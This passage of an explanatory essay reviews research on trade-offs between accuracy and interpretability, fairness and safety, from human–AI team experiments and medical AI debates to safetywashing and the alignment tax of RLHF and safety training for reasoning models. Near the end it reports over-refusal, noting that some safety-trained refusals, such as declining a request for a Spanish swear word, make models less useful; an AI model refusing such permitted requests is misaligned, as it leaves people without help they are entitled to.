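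The radiologists' results look more like those of Bansal and colleagues. The heat maps led them to follow more of the correct advice but overrule less of the wrong advice. By the formula, gaining 9.7 points in s and losing 6.9 in c still improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. The radiologists found no more lesions with the heat maps than without them, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Judging by the figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, up from about 68%.

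With heat maps, both groups outperformed the AI, by 0.7 and 1.6 points, but with scores alone, both did worse than the AI. Senoner and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so they could not strictly establish a team gain. The radiology comparison also depends on how much a missed lesion matters. The AI alone missed 28.6% of the lesions and the radiologists missed 9.6%, so a hospital most worried about missed lesions would want a radiologist involved with or without heat maps.

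### Explanations that people can check

The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each image. If the heat map marked a spot where a component seemed to be missing, they could compare the pictures and see whether the AI was right. The participants who judged beer reviews had no similar way to check the AI. LIME highlighted words they could already read, and those words mostly gave them a reason to agree with the AI.

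*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this with a reanalysis of earlier experiments. It estimates how much information an explanation adds to what people's unaided judgements already contain. On the reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the explanations added hardly anything and, unsurprisingly, barely helped. In an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

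The user also needs enough knowledge to do the checking. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs with an AI's label and asked whether the label was correct. For comparison, the AI alone accepted its label whenever its confidence was above a cut-off. On ImageNet, which contains many everyday objects that most people can recognise, such as teapots, the AI alone was 80.8% accurate. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and the best group with heat maps reached 88.8%. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, every group with confidence scores or heat maps did worse than the AI's 81.1%. Few people can tell similar breeds apart, so a heat map that highlights a dog's ear does little to help them check the label.

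One of the ImageNet heat maps came from a program that picks out the most prominent object and ignores the classifier. People who used it did about as well as those with genuine explanations. Part of the benefit of a heat map may therefore come from directing attention to the right place, even if the map contains no information about the model. Senoner and colleagues compared having a heat map with having none, so their experiments cannot rule this out. The reason for the improvement matters to a developer who wants to know whether the explanation is true, though it may not matter to a factory manager.

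A placebo can separate these effects. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some of their 796 participants random importance scores. Participants had to decide which of two models would better predict Airbnb rental prices. With the random scores, 54.8% of answers were correct, compared with 61.6% for SHAP and 50.9% for the coefficients of a ridge regression, a standard linear model. SHAP's advantage over the placebo came mainly from the version of the task with more inputs. In that version, participants with the random scores were right 60.2% of the time, perhaps because they picked the model with the smaller displayed error. Without a placebo, researchers might have attributed that success to the explanations.

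Technical tests of heat maps are a poor substitute for experiments with people. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common automatic scores of how well a map overlaps with the object in the picture correlated poorly with how accurate people were when using the maps.

Feedback might also teach people when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that gave participants feedback during the main task, so there is still little evidence on how much this helps.

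### What holds on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

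What mattered more was who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One study used the same design for two tasks that illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

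Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones could not tell good advice from bad either.

A newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of the work. By October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

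This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone (p = 0.002), but the researchers report no such association with team gain. This pattern would be expected if explanations mainly move people toward the AI's answers, which makes people more accurate when the AI is the better decision-maker but doesn't make the team better than the AI. The finding is exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for how many they tested. Giving people and the AI separate parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons.

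The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone. If an AI is 99% accurate, a person who rejects only 1% of its correct advice must catch 99% of its mistakes for the team to match the AI.

### Whether doctors should put accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should prefer the more accurate model even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. Unless a less accurate model brings patients some other benefit, London wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Some patients may agree, since participants in a study with citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields.

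Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what clinicians do with it. Clinicians may refuse to use a system they cannot understand, or use it but reject good advice. Research suggests they are more likely to reject good advice when an algorithm seems opaque or when they have seen it make a mistake. Some also want AI only for modest tasks. One pathologist who wanted it to point out suspicious areas told researchers that "it doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate but interpretable system could sometimes be better for patients, and that always putting accuracy first could be a lethal prejudice too.

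The radiology experiment supports their premise. Both groups used the same AI, but the radiologists without heat maps rejected more than a quarter of its correct advice. A hospital that looked only at the AI's own score would have misjudged how well its radiologists would perform with it.

But this experiment does not support choosing a less accurate model. The heat maps were post-hoc explanations of a black box, and Hatherley and colleagues doubt that such explanations can solve the problem because they are approximate and incomplete. Their argument depends on clinicians making better use of interpretable models. In the experiments on apartment prices, people followed an interpretable model no more closely than a black box, and participants in both studies by Bell and colleagues found interpretable models more confusing. None of these people were clinicians, but given these results, the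 burden of proof is on anyone who would give up accuracy for easier use.

Studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more positive results, with better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies and no change in four. But many of those studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI support, so some of the improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

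*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* avoids this problem by comparing AI with and without explanations. The average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

London's comparison with aspirin also supports testing a diagnostic model in a trial where clinicians use the system and researchers follow the patients, although it seems to support judging the model by its accuracy. Doctors trusted aspirin because it relieved their patients' pain, and such a trial would provide the closest equivalent evidence. A model's accuracy on stored records is weaker evidence. For example, the pneumonia network of the 1990s learned from accurate records that asthmatics were at low risk.

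Such a trial could also show how much accuracy is worth giving up. Heat maps added 4.7 points to the radiologists' balanced accuracy, so an interpretable model that helped them as much could be somewhat less accurate than the black box and still lead to better diagnoses. Senoner and colleagues did not test such a model, and they measured diagnoses rather than patients' health.

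## From 2020: how the choice of framing steers research

Fairness and interpretability have conflicted with accuracy in some courts, banks and hospitals, but not in others. Researchers starting a new project have to frame the problem before they know whether they will find a conflict. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that fairness researchers usually frame it as a trade-off, and then treat this modelling choice as a fact about the world.

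### The cost of fairness and the cost of accuracy

Cooper and Abrams illustrate the usual framing with a company that builds cars and planes from a fixed amount of steel. Building more planes means building fewer cars, so the company's options lie on a downward-sloping curve. Researchers draw the same curve for fairness and accuracy, although the two do not draw on a shared resource. Most of these researchers saw a trade-off in experiments and then built it into their equations. Few analysed why it arose, but two teams that did, Dutta and colleagues and Wick and colleagues, found it less rigid than others had assumed.

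The usual wording also determines which goal researchers have to justify. They often write about the "cost of fairness" but seldom about the "cost of accuracy", although the same curve shows both. In Broward County, replacing a single threshold with equal detention rates raised estimated violent crime by 9%. Switching back would remove that extra crime but open a gap of 22 percentage points between the detention rates of black and white defendants. An author who reports only the 9% treats accuracy as the default without defending it, so only fairness has to be justified. Cooper and Abrams name Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who produced these figures, as one of the few teams to discuss costs in both directions.

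The set-up can also hide cases where fairness and accuracy agree. When the labels are biased, a fairer model may also be closer to the truth. But accuracy is measured against those labels, so a model can lose accuracy on the curve by not reproducing past discrimination. Cooper and Abrams note that researchers often cite label bias to explain why fairness matters, then score their models as if the labels were correct.

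This criticism is right about the data but goes too far in blaming the language of optimisation for putting the goals in conflict. If one model is both the fairest and the most accurate, the Pareto frontier is a single point, and an analyst who plots it will see no trade-off. Rodolfa and colleagues looked for a loss of precision in four public programmes and found almost none. Biased labels are the problem, because they can show a conflict that correct labels would not. The charge that fairness is competing with unfairness applies only where the records are biased, so it does not apply to melanoma, where the groups really do differ.

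### Assumptions outside the equation

A parity constraint treats fairness as some rate being equal across groups. Cooper and Abrams argue that fairness sometimes calls for unequal treatment, as in affirmative action, which gives extra help to applicants from groups that had fewer opportunities.

They also object to counting only immediate effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed that policymakers want the highest immediate utility, so their formula leaves out how detention affects a person's later life. Suppose a court detains 100 people who each have a 30% risk of committing a violent crime, and it counts the harm of each detention as a quarter of a crime. The detentions prevent 30 crimes and do harm equal to 25, a net gain of 5. If some of those people lose their jobs while in jail, and the group later commits 10 violent crimes it otherwise would not have, the gain becomes a loss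 of 5. A court that counted later effects would need a higher threshold for detention, and the whole frontier would change.

Collecting more data can improve fairness and accuracy together, but this apparent complementarity can come at the expense of more surveillance, which nobody measured. Several of the papers that recommend collecting more data would do so only for the disadvantaged group, and Cooper and Abrams point out that the authorities often watch these people more closely than others already. One team did include the cost of collecting each piece of information, but assumed that it was the same for everyone, although disclosing gender identity is much riskier for transgender people. Cooper and Abrams suggest setting a limit on surveillance first and then asking how much fairness the developer can gain within it, perhaps from a few well-chosen questions.

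They mainly recommend that researchers state their moral assumptions as openly as their mathematical ones, and vary them to see whether the conclusions hold. If the trade-off framing still does more harm than good, they would consider abandoning it. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) make a related demand of the whole field in *Rigor in AI*, arguing that rigorous research should include scrutiny of the norms that influence it and of the background knowledge behind the choice of what to work on.

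### From the model to the decision

Fazelpour applies a similar criticism to both fairness and interpretability, targeting the belief that a trade-off between two properties of a model is also a trade-off between the corresponding values. People who hold this belief tend to adopt a convenient division of labor, in which engineers map the Pareto frontier and ethicists or the public pick a point on it. Fazelpour sees the same division in a US government campaign to recruit "AI talent", which defined such talent in purely technical terms.

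This arrangement brings in ethicists too late. By the time they see a frontier, engineers have already decided what to predict, how to measure it and what to leave out. The program that selected patients for extra care used health spending as a stand-in for need. An ethicist who traded accuracy against parity on that measure would have been deciding how much weight to give a bad prediction of need. Replacing the measure could have improved both accuracy and fairness.

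Fazelpour also argues that a model's properties can change or disappear once it becomes part of a larger system. Suppose half of group A and half of group B pass each of two tests, and an employer hires only people who pass both. In group A, the same people pass both tests, so the employer hires half of the group. In group B, people who pass one test are no more likely to pass the other, so the employer hires only a quarter. The employer's procedure therefore violates equal selection even though each test satisfies it.

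The same can happen to accuracy when a developer updates a model. The loan officer in the earlier example judges 80% of applicants correctly and has learned to ignore Model Y's advice on the self-employed, who make up 200 of 1,000 applicants. The developer can replace Y with one of two updates.

| Model | Errors on 200 self-employed | Errors on 800 others | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of officer's decisions |
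|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y (current) | 100 | 40 | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Update 1 | 20 | 64 | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| Update 2 | 60 | 32 | 90.8% | 92.8% |

The last column assumes that the officer keeps the old habit, makes 40 mistakes on the self-employed and accepts the advice on everyone else. Update 1 is the more accurate model, but it makes the officer's decisions worse because it is wrong more often where the officer trusts it. Update 2 is 0.8 points less accurate but leads to better decisions.

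The long-term effects of a fairness measure can be better or worse than its short-term effects. Fazelpour cites workplace research in which moving towards equal representation hurt the performance of very homogeneous teams but helped teams that were already somewhat diverse. A short-term loss in performance might therefore lead to a later gain. But if a bank equalises approvals by lending to people who can't repay, their defaults damage their credit records and widen the gap the bank wanted to close.

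These arguments show that a sacrifice in the model can improve the decision, but not how often it does. The argument about larger systems relies partly on people and AI working well together. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Grote and Buchholz also doubt that user studies support this part of the argument.

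Fazelpour accepts that there are still conflicts when we look at the whole system, and mentions some new ones. Consulting more people can improve a decision but delay it. Defining "a good applicant" precisely enough for a computer can also cause disputes in an organisation whose members had got along because each understood the phrase differently.

### The work that each framing favours

The two framings suggest different projects to a researcher with limited time and money.

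| Decision | Work favoured if the goals trade off | Work favoured if the goals may agree |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Accept the recorded outcome and map the frontier | Look for a better measure of the outcome |
| Which model to build | Train the most accurate black box and explain it post hoc | Search the accurate set for a readable or fairer model |
| How to use an explanation | Give it to users | Use it to find and correct faults |
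| How to evaluate | Score the model on stored cases | Test the decisions people make with it |

DARPA's programme and, by Rudin's account, the FICO contest encouraged people to explain black boxes. Rudin's team in New York instead used interpretable models to find errors in its data.

But researchers can combine projects from both columns. Using both framings helps because researchers who assume a conflict may never look for a model that avoids it, and those who assume agreement may never measure the loss.

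### What the field rewards

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) studied what machine learning researchers value. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method. The team chose 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences. Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

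Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites a 2021 version of the study. The 2022 paper argues that this emphasis sustains itself, because researchers who see performance earn recognition pursue it too. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists ten popular values drawn from 100 abstracts. They include performance, but also simplicity, societal implications, and a category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics.

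In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe how such a preference could steer research. Benchmarks are shared tests that let researchers compare methods by score. A new method has to compete with older ones that thousands of people have spent years tuning, so a promising idea can look like a failure. For example, researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods led the field until neural networks had enough computing power and data.

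Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worse for safety and interpretability. Go has rules that define winning, but no rules define what counts as interpretable or safe, so people have to work that out by argument. If researchers settle on a score too early, they may make rapid progress on whichever definition became popular first. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers under several standards at once and accept the best under each, so that a new idea with poor benchmark scores could still get in.

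### How people choose when told of a trade-off

Experiments with the public come closer to testing the effect of a framing. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of understanding an AI system at about 3.7 out of 5. Interpretability mattered more to people when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce, such as jobs or medical care. But when the researchers told people that interpretability would reduce accuracy, they put accuracy first in exactly these cases.

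Longer discussion produced a more mixed result. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The juries favoured accuracy in health care but valued explainability at least as much elsewhere. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects, a benefit that a model's accuracy score doesn't measure.

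In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 online participants to choose one of three systems on behalf of an organisation. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and C was 95% accurate and not transparent. Judging by the average and spread of the answers, about a third chose each. The odds of choosing a more accurate system in medicine were 1.9 times those in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times those in criminal justice.

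The team also told some participants that a system was right 95% of the time and others that it was wrong 5% of the time. The wording had no significant effect on which system they chose, although people who read about accuracy rated their chosen system as slightly more competent and trusted it slightly more.

This result does little to settle the framing dispute, because Hunsicker and colleagues showed every participant a trade-off and told no group that a system might be both accurate and transparent. The 20-point gap was also far larger than the gaps on the credit and school data, where good interpretable models matched the black boxes or came within about a point of them. If a seller described such a case as a 20-point trade-off, the third of buyers who chose C would give up transparency, and the third who chose B would give up part of it, for almost no gain in accuracy.

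None of this evidence shows that the trade-off framing causes researchers to choose different projects. The study of 100 papers shows what influential researchers wrote, and someone who values performance could believe that ethics either reduces or improves it. In the experiments, members of the public chose between finished systems. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the research that would have happened under other rules. DARPA's managers may have funded work on explaining black boxes because they assumed a trade-off, or because black boxes performed best at the time and needed explaining.

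An organiser could test the effect of framing more directly by giving many teams the same data, telling a randomly chosen half that accuracy and interpretability conflict, and counting how many teams in each half try an interpretable model.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Grote and Buchholz grant that a trade-off exists, but argue that people can often resolve it without weighing moral values, because a developer can satisfy both goals or one clearly matters more. They add that the answer can change over time. Scientists may make a discovery with an opaque model, learn which parts of it matter, and build a simpler model that predicts nearly as well, though nobody has yet done this with AlphaFold.

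Grote and Buchholz want developers to deal with questions of knowledge first, and to call on moral values only if a conflict remains. This is almost the opposite of Fazelpour's view, which is that moral questions should come up earlier and more often. Grote and Buchholz's approach works well once everyone agrees on the task, but a bank that decides to predict defaults, and to treat one extra mistake per hundred applicants as negligible, has already made decisions that affect people's lives. They also limit their claim to models that learn from labelled examples, because they think it is unclear what accuracy even means for large models trained on much of the internet.

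*Responsible Practices and Model Performance are Not Competing Goals* (2026), a position paper for ICML, traces many failures of deployed systems to developers who treated responsibility as a final check. It recommends practices for every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system. Its evidence consists of real failures that different choices could have prevented, which shows that neglecting responsibility can ruin performance. To show that the goals don't compete, one would also need to examine systems that performed well without responsible practices and responsible systems that performed worse.

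Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) offer a technical remedy in another ICML paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They describe each goal as a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same when something changes. Fairness demands this when a person's group changes, privacy when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data, and robustness when the setting changes, such as from one hospital to another. Conflicts arise when a developer imposes these demands on every pattern in the data. A causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, lets the developer block only the unacceptable influences.

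The team tested this on 6,000 simulated patients, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulation, age affects readmission directly, through insurance type and through laboratory results. The team counts the effect through laboratory results as legitimate and the other two as unfair. Hospitals differ in their policies and measuring equipment, but only the policies affect readmission. The causal model used only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity. Of five methods, it scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method trained on data from more varied hospitals did best on a hospital outside its training data.

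The causal model's success depends heavily on the study's design. Binkyte and colleagues gave the model the true causal graph, and they acknowledge that its perfect explainability score follows from how they define explainability. Their measures of fairness and privacy both depend on insurance type, so dropping that one input improves both.

The accuracy result needs even more care because only the causal model was given the hospital's identity, while the other methods had to infer it from faulty measurements. Insurance type affects readmission in the simulated data, so dropping it discards useful information. An ordinary model also given the hospital's identity would have had all the causal model's inputs and more, so with enough patients from the same hospitals, it would probably have been at least as accurate.

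The proposal also resolves some conflicts by changing the measure of performance. Binkyte and colleagues would judge a model by its accuracy after conditions change, rather than on data like the training data. That measure is right for the pneumonia patients, because a hospital might start to treat them differently. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care would still lose accuracy. Despite their title, the team accepts that some tensions have no solution, and that people may consider it unfair to base a prediction even on a genuine cause. In such cases a causal graph makes the choice easier to see.

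Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, would keep the conflicts. They cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon about programs that must select the same share of two groups. If b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that are actually qualified, then:

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

A program that selects 50% of a group in which 60% are qualified must be wrong about at least 10% of that group. If 40% of the other group are qualified, selecting 50% of them means being wrong about at least 10% of that group too. No other selection rate shared by both groups makes the sum of these two error rates smaller. If the shares of qualified people are correct, no causal model or better process can avoid these errors. Other fairness rules, such as equal opportunity, often reduce accuracy much less, so Dai and Xiao conclude that the size of the trade-off depends on the rule.

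They want developers to track several conflicting measures because each represents some group's idea of fairness, and dropping one silences the people who hold it. They also claim that a model trained for conflicting goals is less likely to overfit to any one of them. One of their examples is a vision system that learned to label objects and judge distances together. It improved on both tasks with PCGrad, a training method that removes the conflicting part of each task's signal. Neither task involved ethics, and PCGrad worked by reducing conflict, so the example is weak support for keeping conflicting measures.

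### The case against assuming agreement

Complementarity appeals to companies because it implies that ethics will pay for itself. But justifying fairness by better performance fails wherever performance doesn't improve. A defendant may be entitled to a reason that a lawyer can challenge, even if giving reasons makes the court's predictions slightly worse. Cooper and Abrams complained that the phrase "cost of fairness" puts the burden of justification on fairness. The strong form of complementarity can do the same, by requiring proof that fairness raises accuracy.

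Defenders can reply that the weak form only requires a developer to check whether giving up fairness or interpretability is necessary before doing so. People can hold that view and still want fairness when it lowers performance. Fazelpour takes this position and looks for ways to serve both values without making either depend on the other.

Assuming there is no trade-off can also hide real losses, which then fall on people who had no say. Equalising false positive rates in Broward County raised violent crime by an estimated 7%, which means more victims if the arrest records are sound. XGBoost identified an additional seven expensive houses per hundred inspections compared with the best interpretable model, although overall accuracy was almost the same. A manager who believes that responsible practices never reduce performance has no reason to look for such differences. The obvious answer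 is to measure any loss that remains after a serious search for models that avoid it, and to publish the result even when it is embarrassing. This brings back the frontier as a way to check claims that there is no trade-off.

In AI safety, assuming agreement also carries the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) name this practice by analogy with greenwashing. They tested dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into a single score, using the weighted sum that captures most of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse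 of the other.

The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and about the same for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore score higher on both by building a more capable model, without any work specific to safety. Other risks grew with capability. More capable models looked less safe, for example, on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report these correlations, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability alone does not solve.

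For example, suppose that among past models, each extra point of capability came with an extra 0.8 points on a truthfulness test. A company then releases a model that scores 10 points higher on capability and 9 points higher on truthfulness. From the past pattern, we would expect a truthfulness gain of 8 points, so at most one point looks like the result of special effort.

One reply is that users benefit from all nine points. If capability makes models more truthful, the two goals are aligned, as complementarity predicts, and the finding matters mainly for deciding where to spend extra money on safety. Another is that a correlation across models doesn't show what caused it. Developers may have put more safety training into their more capable models, in which case some of the expected eight points also came from safety work. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since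 a test that scored models at random would be unrelated to capability and would measure nothing about safety.

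## From 2021: whether safety and interpretability cost language models capability

A bank that wants a readable or fair credit model applies that constraint while choosing the model, whereas developers of language models usually apply theirs after initial training. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. They then train it on much less data to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests. Both stages adjust the same weights, so training a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes can also make it worse at algebra.

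The simplest way to measure the alignment tax is to test the same model before and after the second stage. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training, defines the tax on reasoning in this way. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score with its original weights θ₀, and J(θ) is its score with the new weights θ, then:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

A model that drops from 60% to 55% has a tax of five points, and one that improves has none. The result depends on how well the developers trained the model, just as the bank's estimate depended on whether its analysts had stopped at rule list D. The unavoidable tax is the smallest drop that any training method could achieve for the same level of safety, so a single before-and-after test can only show that this tax is no larger than the measured drop.

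### Taxes and bonuses in the first assistants

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested a very mild form of alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They put a 4,600-word prompt before every question and left the models' weights unchanged. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

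On two tests of writing Python programs, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but it improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though the test's formatting affected scores much more. An intervention that harms small models' performance can therefore improve that of larger ones. But a prompt is a weak intervention, and the team warned that stronger ones might still reduce capability.

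OpenAI's researchers did change the weights. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3, which simply continued a user's text, into an assistant called InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
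3. The assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, and training made the answers that the reward model scored highly more likely.

The third step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that OpenAI preferred, training maximises:

average of [R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the copy from the first step. The β term penalises answers that the copy would be unlikely to give. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting z, a passage from GPT-3's original training text.

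Without the γ term, the model got worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), at choosing plausible continuations of a text (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. Mixing in the original text shrank all of these losses and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on the other three. The team also raised β to keep the model closer to its starting point, but this lost much of the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Most of the first measured loss in capability therefore came from the training method, and developers could avoid it without making the assistant less helpful.

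The tax also depended on what counted as performance. At the largest size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have used only the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For customers who wanted their instructions followed, alignment greatly improved performance. Both models came from the same original network, so greater size or better data cannot explain that gain, though they can explain gains in the comparisons behind the charge of safetywashing.

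The two final training runs for alignment took about 65 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. That was less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep the alignment tax low because a high one would give people a reason to use capable models that nobody had aligned.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size, much as Askell and colleagues had found with prompts. Small models lost capability, while large ones gained. RLHF improved performance on almost all the language tests, and developers could combine it with training in specialised skills such as Python coding. The team also found that the gain in reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence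 between the trained model and the original, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. If damage to other skills grows with divergence, early improvements in behaviour do less damage than later ones of the same size.

These results are weaker evidence about safety than the word "alignment" suggests. InstructGPT mainly learned to do what users asked, and it produced far more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Training a model to refuse is a different task, and it can conflict with being helpful.

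### Reasoning models

By early 2025, developers were training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when safety training follows this reasoning training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the general-purpose Qwen-32B-instruct, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses.

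They compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, the model refuses after a brief thought in fixed wording, while in SafeChain it reasons at length before responding. AIME24 and MATH500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains doctoral-level science questions. The last column gives the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered in a way an automatic judge considered harmful.

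| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by seven points. Part of SafeChain's loss could be chance, since AIME24 has only 30 problems and a ten-point drop is three more wrong answers. DirectRefusal's losses are far too large to be chance.

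The table also shows a loss of safety when capability increased. Reasoning training raised the average score by almost 23 points and the share of harmful answers by almost 44 points. An author who used the safe model as the baseline could report this as safety lost by adding capability, just as Cooper and Abrams asked researchers to consider what is lost by pursuing accuracy.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model.

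| Model and stage | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B, before safety training | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B, before safety training | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO32B, DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| LIMO32B, SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer, so the loss can't be a trade-off for safety. DeepSeek32B lost only one point with the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain suited it better because a related DeepSeek model had written the dataset's responses, though its safety also improved less.

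They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only for the two-stage procedure they tested. Its safety stage contained no reasoning problems, so it lacked the remedy Ouyang and colleagues had used. Training on a thousand examples of brief thinking probably taught the model to think briefly about everything. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to refine reasoning.

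The safety measure is also crude. Huang and colleagues give a request for a Spanish swear word as an example of a harmful question. Many people would see nothing wrong with answering, so some of the refusals that improve the safety score may just make the model less useful.

### Ways to lower the tax

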